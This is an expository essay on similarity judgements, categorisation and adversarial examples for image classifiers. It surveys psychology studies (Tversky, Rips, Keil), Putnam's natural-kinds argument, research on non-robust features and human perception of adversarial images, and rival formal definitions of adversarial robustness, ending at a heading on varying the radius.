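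The same thing happened with shapes. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters for about a millisecond each and asked 32 people whether the two were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard the person knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

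Tversky explained these results with a **contrast model**, which treats each thing as a set of features:

similarity of a to b = θ × (features they share) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has).

The number α is larger than β when people focus on a, the thing they are asked about. If each stroke of a letter is one feature, F and E share three features, and E has one more. With θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2.

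The model also allows one pair of things to be both more similar and more different than another pair. In one of Tversky's tests, 67% of one group of students judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% of another group judged them more different. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more features the two countries shared and more that distinguished them.

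Other items in view matter as well. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria:

| Third choice | Sweden | Hungary | Third choice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When the list included Poland, students tended to group Poland with Hungary and Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they grouped Norway with Sweden, which left Austria with Hungary. Tversky concluded that people classify things by similarity, but that the classification also changes how similar the things seem.

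In *Similarity in context*, Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) found that people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No fixed distance measure can produce these judgements, because the target's distance to A would have to be smaller than itself.

Similarity could still help decide class despite these results, since the contrast model is a measure of similarity and people could sort things with it. Tversky also warned against rejecting symmetry altogether, because it holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. But the results do limit learned distances such as LPIPS. LPIPS gives two images the same distance whichever is compared with the other and whatever other images are in view, so it can match people's judgements only approximately.

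### More like a coin, more likely a pizza

Lance Rips (1989) tested whether people classify by similarity. In one experiment, he asked participants to estimate the sizes of an American quarter and the smallest pizza, then described a round object halfway between the two sizes. If a participant estimated 1 inch and 5 inches, for example, the object was 3 inches across. Some participants decided whether it was a quarter or a pizza, and others decided which it was more similar to.

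Sixty-three percent of those who classified the object chose the class whose members vary in size, such as pizzas, while 69% of those who judged similarity chose the class whose members are all the same size, such as quarters. The natural explanation is that people know a rule. The law fixes the size of a quarter, so a 3-inch disc can't be one, but someone could make a very small pizza.

Smith and Sloman (1994) found that this result was fragile. In their first experiment, people's judgements of category and similarity didn't differ. They did differ in a second experiment, in which participants thought aloud as Rips's had, but the gap was small. Participants chose the variable class 67% of the time when classifying and 50% of the time when judging similarity.

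When Smith and Sloman added that the object was silver-coloured, 77% of participants classified it as a quarter, and 74% judged it more similar to a quarter. Most participants thus went by visible resemblance rather than the rule about size, so people may apply such rules mainly when something prompts them to reason carefully. But when people know how a category's features cause one another, their classifications again differ from their similarity judgments, even without thinking aloud.

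An exemplar model can reproduce the pizza result if similarity falls off faster with distance around quarters than around pizzas. Suppose the rate c is 2 per inch for quarters and 0.5 for pizzas. The 3-inch disc is 2 inches from both a quarter and the smallest pizza, so its similarity is e^(−4) ≈ 0.02 to the quarter and e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 to the pizza. But if c is the same for both, the disc is at least as similar to a quarter as to any pizza, because every other pizza is farther away. The model therefore needs one measure of similarity for classifying and another for comparing. That is reasonable psychology, but it means the measure used for classifying already reflects how much each class varies.

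### Transformed animals and hidden structure

Rips also told participants about a bird that came to look like an insect after a chemical accident. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird.

Estes and Hampton (2002) repeated this study and found the split only when the same people made both kinds of judgement. Even then, fewer than 30% of them showed it. *Concepts in Human Adults* discusses a similar case, in which toxic contamination had made a bird look like an insect, to argue that adults who have learned about the deeper nature of things often still use concepts in an everyday way.

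Frank Keil (1989) studied how children think about such changes. In one story, doctors dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children tended to say that it was now a skunk, while older children, like most adults, tended to say that it was still a raccoon. But even the older children accepted such changes for things that people make, and agreed that a coffeepot cut up and rebuilt as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder.

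Keil's results suggest that children come to believe an animal's class depends on something other than its appearance, but they don't show that this belief is true. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that it is true of natural kinds.

Putnam imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and people drink it and wash in it. Putnam argued that it isn't water, because water is whatever has the same hidden structure as the liquid in our own lakes, which is H₂O. He thought this was already true in 1750, when nobody could have told the two liquids apart. A glass of each would look the same but belong to a different class. Ice and steam, by contrast, look nothing alike but are the same substance.

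Not everyone accepts this. People call the contents of a muddy pond "water" but don't call weak tea that, even if the tea contains more H₂O. So the ordinary use of the word can't depend only on hidden structure.

A defender of similarity could also say that H₂O and XYZ aren't similar once we count their chemistry, and that Keil's raccoon is still very similar to other raccoons on the inside. This saves the similarity view, but only by counting properties that no photograph records. If Putnam is right about dogs, two identical images could show a dog and a perfect robot copy of one, and no distance between images could separate them because it would be 0.

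### A digit, a dog and a speed limit

In a later paper, Hampton observes that many everyday concepts appear to be based on similarity, though others aren't. Whether a small visible difference can change a thing's class depends on whether appearance, hidden nature or rules determine that class.

A mark is a handwritten 3 because of how it looks. No hidden fact settles its class, as ancestry does for a dog, so if competent readers all see a 3, it's hard to say what could make them wrong. A small visible difference can therefore change the class. Closing the two gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8, while a thicker pen or a different colour of ink changes far more of the image and leaves a 3. A change that nobody can see won't affect a clear 3. The similarity view is strongest for handwritten digits, but the similarity that matters is in the shape of the strokes.

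A dog is a dog because of its biology and ancestry. Even a large change in its appearance, such as shaving it or dyeing its coat, can't turn it into a cat. Appearance is only evidence of what the animal is, though a small detail can be very good evidence. In the United States, the venomous coral snake has red bands that touch yellow ones, while the harmless scarlet kingsnake has red bands that touch black ones. Painting over the bands would make the coral snake harder to recognise, but it would still be venomous.

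Editing a photograph of a dog does nothing to the dog, but it can produce an image in which nobody would see one. Whether "dog" is still the right label depends on who supplies the label and whether they are labelling the animal or the image. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so this matters for most of the dataset. The other four are vehicles, which are more like Keil's coffeepot, because a truck rebuilt thoroughly enough would stop being a truck.

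For speed limits, a rule decides which differences count. Signs for 30 and 80 may differ only in a few strokes on the left of the first digit, but those strokes determine whether driving at 50 is legal. A new 80 sign looks much more like a new 30 sign than a faded, bent and muddy 30 sign does, but the two 30 signs set the same limit. A sign whose first digit is halfway between a 3 and an 8 doesn't set a limit of 55.

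A small visible change to a sign can alter how it reads without altering the rule. If a vandal paints the 3 on a 30 speed limit sign into an 8, drivers will read 80, but the limit the authority set is normally still 30. A classifier that outputs "80" has read the digits correctly but got the limit wrong.

Speeds fall into classes with an exact threshold, like the dark and light one-pixel images from earlier. In a 30 zone, a car at 29.9 is within the limit and a car at 30.1 is breaking it. Because the threshold is written down, we can calculate that a car at 25 can go up to 5 faster and stay legal, but nobody can calculate in the same way how much a photograph of a dog can change and still show a dog.

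## Who or what decides the correct label

As with the vandalised speed limit sign, a classifier's answer on an adversarial example can be right by one standard and wrong by another, so calling it a mistake requires choosing a standard.

Suppose someone edits a handwritten 3 a little at a time until 70 out of 100 viewers read it as a 5. Of the rest, 25 still read a 3 and 5 can't decide. Network A labels the edited image "3" and network B labels it "5". Which of them is wrong depends on the standard:

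| Standard | Correct label | Network in error |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the source image | 3 | B |
| Intention of whoever made the image | Depends on what they meant | Depends on what they meant |
| Human viewers | 5 | A |
| Statistical pattern of the dataset | The label that most often goes with such images, if there are any | Unclear |

### The source image's label

Robust accuracy scores a perturbed image against the label of its source image. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explicitly count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image. They assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class.

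They also give two reasons for not defining a mistake as disagreement with people. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have a correct answer whatever people think. And if people's answers were right by definition, no image could fool a person.

The source label requires no extra labeling, because researchers know it before any attack begins. But suppose the editor keeps changing an image of a 3 until every pixel matches a 5 that is already in the test set. This standard then gives the same image two labels, 3 because the editing started from a 3 and 5 because that is its label in the test set. A classifier receives only the pixels, so its answer must be wrong under at least one of these labels. The source label is reliable only while the edits don't change the true label, and it can't be used to detect when they do.

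### The maker's intention

A forger who edits a 3 on a cheque to pass for a 5 intends a 5, while a researcher who wants to fool a network but keep the digit readable intends a 3. If intention decides the label, the 70 viewers misread the researcher's digit. Intention often matters for ordinary handwriting. If a postcode is badly written, the post office wants to know which digit the sender meant.

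Intention can also settle what belongs in a picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) gives the example of lens flares, streaks of light that a camera lens adds to an image. They are usually flaws, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film, so Buckner concludes that those flares are part of the scene.

However, someone may mean to write a 3 and produce a 5. Two people could also produce identical images while intending different digits, and no classifier could then give both images the intended label. Most adversarial examples come from a search for any change that alters a network's answer, so there may be no intended digit. Buckner points out that such images have no purpose except to make people and networks disagree, and that there is usually no fact about what they "really" show.

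### Human viewers

Human viewers seem to be the best authority on handwritten digits, because a digit's class depends on how it looks. The human study of altered digits described earlier used this standard.

But "what people see" depends on which people we ask, how long they may look and which answers they may give, so we have to specify all three. We also need a rule for disagreement. If a new label requires 70% agreement, the edited digit counts as a 5, but it would have no label if one more viewer had read it as a 3. The experiments later in this section show how much these conditions matter.

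### The statistical pattern of the dataset

Every dataset comes from a process that produces images and labels, such as people writing digits on forms. Under the statistical standard, an image's correct label is the one this process would most often give it. Any pattern that predicts the label counts as evidence, whether or not people can see it.

One problem with a strict statistical standard is that a pattern can be an accident of the dataset, like the extra pixel that Jacobsen and colleagues added to MNIST training digits. Under that standard, moving the pixel could change the correct label of an image of a 3, even though the 3 itself is unchanged.

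Another problem is that the process may never produce images like the edited 3. If nobody's handwriting contains a 3 with faint grey strokes that make it look like a 5, we have no frequencies to base its label on. We have to extend the pattern beyond the data, and networks A and B may extend it differently even if they agree on every ordinary digit.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known evidence that datasets contain predictive patterns people can't see. They define a **feature** as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

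- A **useful feature** agrees with the label on average, so the average of y × f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- A **robust feature** stays useful under attack. If an attacker picks the allowed change δ that makes y × f(x + δ) as low as possible for each image, the average is still at least some positive number γ.
- A **useful, non-robust feature** is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label.

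Suppose each image has a "shape" value of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a "texture" value of 0.1 or −0.1 respectively. Multiplying the texture value by ten puts both features on the same scale. Each then matches the label perfectly and has a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can change either value by 0.2 before scaling, the shape feature's usefulness falls to 0.8, but the texture feature's falls to 10 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −1. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it doesn't include attacks.

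Texture can even be the better evidence. Suppose the two values now vary within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.05 for texture. If they vary independently and follow bell curves, the best classifier uses the score shape + 40 × texture. An image with a shape of 1 and a texture of 0.1 scores 5. Lowering its texture by 0.2 brings the score to −3 and changes the answer. To change the answer through shape alone, shape would have to fall by more than 5. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this task and traced the vulnerability to a mismatch between l2 distance and the distance that best separates the classes.

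### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed shift to the next class on the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Change the image by at most 0.5 in l2 distance so that the network gives it the target label.
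4. Store the altered image with the target label.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, using an l2 limit of 3. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
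| Altered images, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When targets are random, a person can infer almost nothing about an image's label by looking at it. The attack may leak a little visible information about the target, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

The fixed shift is a harder test because the visible content predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only from what people see would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to 0%. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something about deer from altered pictures of cats.

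Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each original training image, they changed an unrelated photograph until it produced the same internal signals as that image in an adversarially trained network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the changed photographs had a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 21.9% at an l2 limit of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original training images gave a robust accuracy of 0%.

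"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose the measure of similarity by which useful features count as fragile. This gives some support to the statistical standard, since a network that relies on a pattern people cannot see may be using real evidence about the class.

But the experiment doesn't show that a network is correct when it classifies an altered image of a cat as a deer. In ordinary photographs, the visible and invisible features usually indicate the same class. The altered image combines the visible features of a cat with the invisible features of a deer, and ordinary data contain few such conflicts, if any. High accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't establish which features should determine the label when they conflict.

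### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Distill*'s discussion of the paper, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful to learn. Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards the target label while keeping ten others, trained on the same task, at the original label. This is meant to avoid any pattern that networks generally associate with the target class.

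With an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time. The same images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from a standard attack.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both kinds of image:

| Attack used to make the training images | True label on ordinary test images | Shifted label |
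|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |

After training on Nakkiran's images, the network mostly labeled cats "deer", as a person would after learning from the same examples. Even with the standard attack, the network gave the shifted label more often than the true one, so the visible features had more influence than the invisible ones. The balance depends on the attack, though. With a standard l2 attack limited to 2.5, the network gave the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3% of the time.

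Nakkiran also built a task where adversarial examples come from overfitting. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

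Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing the other faults won't remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens their explanation of why many attacks work on several networks, since the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful.

Eric Wallace, another contributor to the discussion, argued that the original experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another. The first network was trained on correct labels, and what it learned shaped every altered image. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried that information to the second network.

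Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the data. For example, we could add a term to the shape feature that is zero on every real image but changes sharply just outside that set. Under the definition, every dataset therefore has non-robust features, even if these differ from robust ones only on images that never occur. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that their formal definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea, and argued that their experiments show something stronger.

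### Features that share space

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from how they store features. A layer with n signals can store only n completely independent features. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more by letting them overlap slightly, which researchers call **superposition**.

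The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose a "deer" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Activating one of those by 0.2 adds 0.02 to the deer signal, which the network can filter out. Activating all 50 by 0.2 adds 1, as if a deer were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 signals. They varied how often each feature appeared, which changes how much the network relies on superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Networks that arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions were less vulnerable than the trend predicted, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount.

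For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to break the classifier's signals into separate features. This worked better for adversarially trained versions, which suggests that their features overlap less. Under a strong attack, the last group of layers had about 2.8 times as many active features as on clean images. But nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, and they acknowledge that there may be other causes.

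One explanation of the mislabelled-image result is that an attack contains combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, and a new network can learn from these combinations. If so, the altered cat may contain no hidden trace of a deer in any ordinary sense. The network labels the image "deer" because many small signals add up in the space where it stores the deer feature. This would weaken the case for accepting the label as correct, even though the signals carry information about real classes.

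### Real patterns or artefacts

Buckner argues that the debate has mostly considered whether these features are meaningless noise or real patterns in the world. They could also be **artefacts**, which Buckner describes as predictive patterns that come from how an instrument or mind processes its input.

Lens flares, for example, show where the lights in a scene are, but much of their appearance comes from the lens. Another example is the jagged shapes Buckner saw during visual migraines while living in Germany. These migraines occurred only when Buckner was cycling through one forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees, so the shapes perfectly predicted the forest even though they weren't part of it.

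We can't dismiss a pattern just because people don't see it. Some animals have an extra type of colour-sensing cell and can see strong contrasts in bird plumage that looks dull to most people. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display works.

Buckner connects this to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about later emeralds. Goodman thought we prefer "green" only because we are used to it. W.V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of which properties are worth tracking. Buckner points out that this doesn't rule out other useful properties, and that networks may have found some of them.

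Buckner suggests three ways to tell real patterns from artefacts:

- **Find out how the pattern arises.** Early image-generating networks produced checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the step size of one operation and could then reduce them.
- **Look for the same pattern with different methods.** If networks with different designs and settings all find it, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.
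- **Intervene on the pattern.** If changing it has predictable effects on the thing we are studying, it is probably more than an artefact. Treating a migraine changes nothing in the forest.

Nakkiran's examples fooled a new network less than 1% of the time, so they fail the test of whether different methods agree. Examples from standard attacks fool new networks more often, but agreement between networks is limited evidence if they learned from the same photographs and store features in similar ways. Such networks could share an error, just as many cameras produce lens flare.

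Intervention is a good test in science but is hard to apply to photographs. In Buckner's example of protein folding, a useful pattern might tell scientists how to produce a particular fold. Editing a photograph doesn't change the animal in it, so we would have to find what causes the pattern in real animals and change that.

A real pattern in an image doesn't necessarily determine the correct label. Buckner says that whether something is an artefact can depend on our purpose. If the aim is to read digits as people do, an image that clearly shows a 3 should be labelled "3", even if it also contains an invisible pattern that predicts "5".

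### Viewers under time pressure

If human viewers decide the correct label, it matters whether small changes can mislead them too. Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people with images from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They gave ten networks a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye, then designed each change to fool all ten at once.

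Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt the viewer's processing of it. The viewer then chose between the two classes. The changes to the images had an l-infinity size of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. As a control, the researchers flipped the same change upside down before adding it to the image.

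Most people made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the control images. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who saw spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who saw the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of people, probably using the same data. It reports that the error rate increased by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

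In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, a viewer might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". With changes of 40/255, people chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups. Blur alone wouldn't favour one wrong answer, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues asked whether they had fooled hurried viewers or changed the true class of the images. They concluded that they had fooled the viewers, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. This treats the unhurried judgment as the correct label, which seems reasonable, but it means the experiment mostly changed people's choices under time pressure and did not change the labels.

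There are exceptions. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat and dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on control images. They note that large changes may have hidden important parts of some pictures. Elsayed and colleagues show a picture of a cat, not used in the experiment, that already resembled a dog and looks even more like one after the attack, however long one looks. The source image's label still makes it a cat, but viewers might reasonably call it a dog.

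Elsayed and colleagues add that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time to view an image will need a better source of truth than people's own labels. If those labels define the correct answer, an attack that changes them also changes the correct answer.

### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict how a network will label strange images. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns that look meaningless but that a network labels as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a random one from the set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

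With all 48 labels on the screen, people also agreed with the network more often than chance on 79% of the images, and on 81% when the question was simply "What is this?"

These results suggest that people notice some of the features that networks use, but they don't show that the images are bagels or pinwheels. The instructions required people to choose a label, and some might have answered "nothing" if allowed. Tramèr and colleagues' "garbage" label would fit many of these patterns.

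The experiment closest to the edited 3 used 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered, in some cases changing 14% of the pixels. People were asked which digit the machine had seen, and they couldn't choose the original one. On 73% of the images, they agreed with the machine more often than chance. But someone who clearly sees a 3 can still guess that a machine would answer "5". The question was worded for people who read the digit differently from the machine, so their guesses aren't new labels.

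*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argues that even this agreement is weak and varies greatly between people and images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and the short list of answers helped them. Agreement fell to near chance in five further experiments that controlled for such details.

### Small biases without a time limit

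Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, a range that includes the usual limits for photographs. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The table shows how far their choices favoured the version a network would pick, averaged over the sizes of change.

| The two versions | People | Bias above 50% (95% interval) |
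|---|---|---|
| One altered to look more like its own class to a network, one less | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| One altered towards another class, one with the same change mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| One altered towards one wrong class, one towards a different wrong class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The bias was small, but it appeared for every class tested and grew with the size of the change. This is good evidence that people respond slightly to patterns they would normally dismiss as noise, and it makes the distinction between "human" and "machine" features less sharp than researchers assumed early in the debate.

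In one test, people chose which of two nearly identical versions of a photograph looked more like a sheep, although the photograph didn't show one. Their choices aren't evidence that the labels changed, because a person can pick one version and still be certain that neither shows a sheep. If 56 out of 100 people pick the version altered towards "sheep", that result describes how the two images compare, whereas robust accuracy depends on what each image shows.

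Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robustly trained networks fool people more easily. This finding bears more directly on labels because it concerns the categories people report. If people still report the new category when they have plenty of time and can answer freely, then the label has changed by the human standard, and a network that changes its answer in the same way is right.

A panel can therefore stand in for the labelling oracle only under specified conditions. For the edited 3, panel members should see the image on its own for as long as they like, answer the question "What does this show?" and be allowed to say "no digit" or "can't tell". If 70 of 100 still answer "5", network B's label matches what most people see, although the correct entry for the forms the 3 came from may still be 3.

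## Rival definitions of robustness

If a panel reads the edited 3 as a 5, robust accuracy still counts the answer "5" as wrong, because it uses the original image's label. Other definitions compare the answer with something else, and the same classifier can score perfectly under one definition but fail on half of all inputs under another.

### What to compare the answer with

Suppose someone changes an input x into a nearby input x′. Let h be the classifier and c the labelling oracle, so h(x′) is the classifier's answer on the changed input and c(x′) is that input's true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions by what they compare h(x′) with. The changed input counts as adversarial under:

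- **prediction change** if h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's own answer on the original;
- **corrupted instance** if h(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original;
- **error region** if h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the changed input.

Under each definition, a classifier's risk is the share of inputs that have at least one such x′ in their epsilon-ball.

A certificate proves that the classifier's answer is constant throughout a ball, so it rules out prediction change there. Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, and it equals 100% minus the corrupted-instance risk if the test labels are right. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the error-region risk is the share of inputs within epsilon of that set.

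In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the error-region risk "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". The second name is a little misleading, because the answer must be constant and also match the true label of the original.

### One task and three classifiers

A small example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true label is A below 0.50 and B from 0.50 up, and epsilon is 0.05. The "perfect" classifier switches from A to B at 0.50, the "late" classifier switches at 0.52, and the "constant" classifier always outputs A.

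| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Late | 2% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Constant | 50% | 0% | 50% | 55% |

The ball around any input from 0.45 to 0.55 reaches the border at 0.50, where the perfect classifier's answer changes. These inputs are 10% of the total, so the prediction-change risk is 10%. The corrupted-instance risk is also 10%, because the classifier's answer on the original input is always the true label. The perfect classifier therefore has a robust accuracy of only 90%. Its error-region risk is 0% because it makes no mistakes.

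The late classifier's answer changes inside the ball around any input from 0.47 to 0.57, so its prediction-change risk is also 10%. Its corrupted-instance risk is 10% too. An input with true label A fails if its ball reaches 0.52, which happens from 0.47 to 0.50, or for 3% of inputs. An input with true label B fails if its ball contains anything below 0.52, which happens from 0.50 to 0.57, or for 7%. The late classifier therefore has the same robust accuracy as the perfect one, as does any classifier that switches once, somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55.

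The error-region risk does separate them. The late classifier is wrong from 0.50 to 0.52, and the inputs within 0.05 of a mistake run from 0.45 to 0.57, which is 12%. This figure includes both kinds of adversarial example. Moving 0.54 down to 0.51 gives a sensitivity-based example, because the answer changes from B to A while the true label stays B. Moving 0.48 up to 0.51 gives an invariance-based example, because the true label changes from A to B while the answer stays A.

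**Constant.** This classifier ignores its input and always gives the same answer, so its prediction-change risk is 0%, the best possible score. Its corrupted-instance risk is 50%, because it mislabels every B even when the input is unchanged. The error-region risk also counts the inputs from 0.45 to 0.50. The classifier labels these correctly, but a small change can turn them into Bs that it mislabels.

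The error-region risk has an odd feature of its own. A classifier that switches at 0.501 is wrong about only 0.1% of inputs, but 10.1% of inputs are within 0.05 of one of its mistakes. A tiny flaw thus takes the risk from 0% to just over 10%. That is the right answer if an attacker can always find the flaw, but it gives little credit for making mistakes rare. (Measures that average over the ball treat rare mistakes differently.)

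### When the definitions agree

According to Diochnos and colleagues, all three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and the true label stays the same throughout each ball. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree with each other under the second condition alone, which is the label-preservation assumption. If no inputs in the example fell between 0.45 and 0.55, the classes would be far enough apart for the perfect classifier to score 0% under all three definitions.

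Without these conditions, the definitions can differ by a large factor. Suppose each input is a long list of bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the true label is "yes" if two particular bits are both 1. A learning algorithm has produced a rule that outputs "yes" only if those two bits and 18 others are all 1. The definitions disagree on how many bits we must flip, on average, to make this rule fail.

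- Under prediction change, the answer is about 10. The rule nearly always says "no", and about half of its 20 bits are 0, so we have to flip all of those to get a "yes".
- Under the error-region definition, the answer is about 1. We only have to set the two bits that matter to 1. The true label is then "yes", but the rule almost always still says "no".

The prediction-change definition makes this rule look ten times as robust as it is, even though the rule already misclassifies nearly a quarter of inputs. Diochnos and colleagues proved general versions of both results and found the same pattern in rules learned by two standard algorithms.

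The corrupted-instance definition can also be far too strict. Gourdeau and colleagues consider tasks where the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any of those bits changes the true label, so a perfect classifier correctly changes its answer too. Its corrupted-instance risk is therefore 100% even if an attacker can flip only one bit, although its error-region risk is 0%.

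Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that always identifies real mistakes. But they proved that low error-region risk can be extremely hard to achieve. Suppose inputs are lists of 10,000 random bits and a classifier is wrong about 1% of them. Whatever the task and the classifier, an attacker who can flip about 117 bits per input can turn at least half of all inputs into ones the classifier gets wrong. With about 234 bits, the attacker can do this to 99% of inputs. This is because, in a space with so many dimensions, even a small set of errors has a great many points near it, however the errors are arranged.

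They acknowledge that this result applies to evenly distributed bits, not photographs. It does show that a classifier with a low ordinary error rate may still have a high error-region risk.

### Labels that nobody has

The main difficulty with the error-region definition is that it requires the true label of every input in the ball. We can compute the corrupted-instance risk at a test image using only the classifier and the image's label in the dataset. For the error-region risk at a CIFAR-10 image with an epsilon of 8/255, we would need labels for up to 17³⁰⁷² images.

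A search is more practical than a complete check, but it has a similar problem. An attack on a network can calculate how each pixel affects the network's scores but not how it affects the votes of a human panel, so it can't predict which changes will alter the true label. Researchers can still show people the images an attack produces, as in the CIFAR-10 relabelling study described earlier. Every mistake that people confirm counts towards the error-region risk, but finding no mistakes doesn't prove there are none.

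Missing labels cause problems in learning as well as testing. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label is either the first or second bit of the input, and the two bits are always equal in the data. A classifier that uses either bit therefore makes no errors on ordinary inputs, and it is impossible to learn from any amount of data which bit determines the label.

If an attacker flips the first bit, the two possible rules disagree about the new input, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. This is true for every input, so the classifier's error-region risks under the two rules add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. An image classifier could face the same problem if two features always occur together in photographs and an attacker can separate them.

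Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how inputs are distributed, efficient learning of this kind is impossible for all but trivial sets of rules, even if an attacker can flip only one bit. Learning becomes easier if the learner can ask for the true label of any input it chooses, because a learner that works out the rule exactly makes no errors for an attacker to find. For images, this would require asking people to label synthetic pictures.

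This may explain why *exact in the ball* robustness has had much less attention than *constant in the ball* robustness, as the 2023 thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes. Diochnos and colleagues suggest keeping the definition of robustness separate from the method of estimating it. On this view, robust accuracy estimates how often a classifier is safe from mistakes, and the estimate is good only where the true label doesn't change.

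### Letting the radius vary

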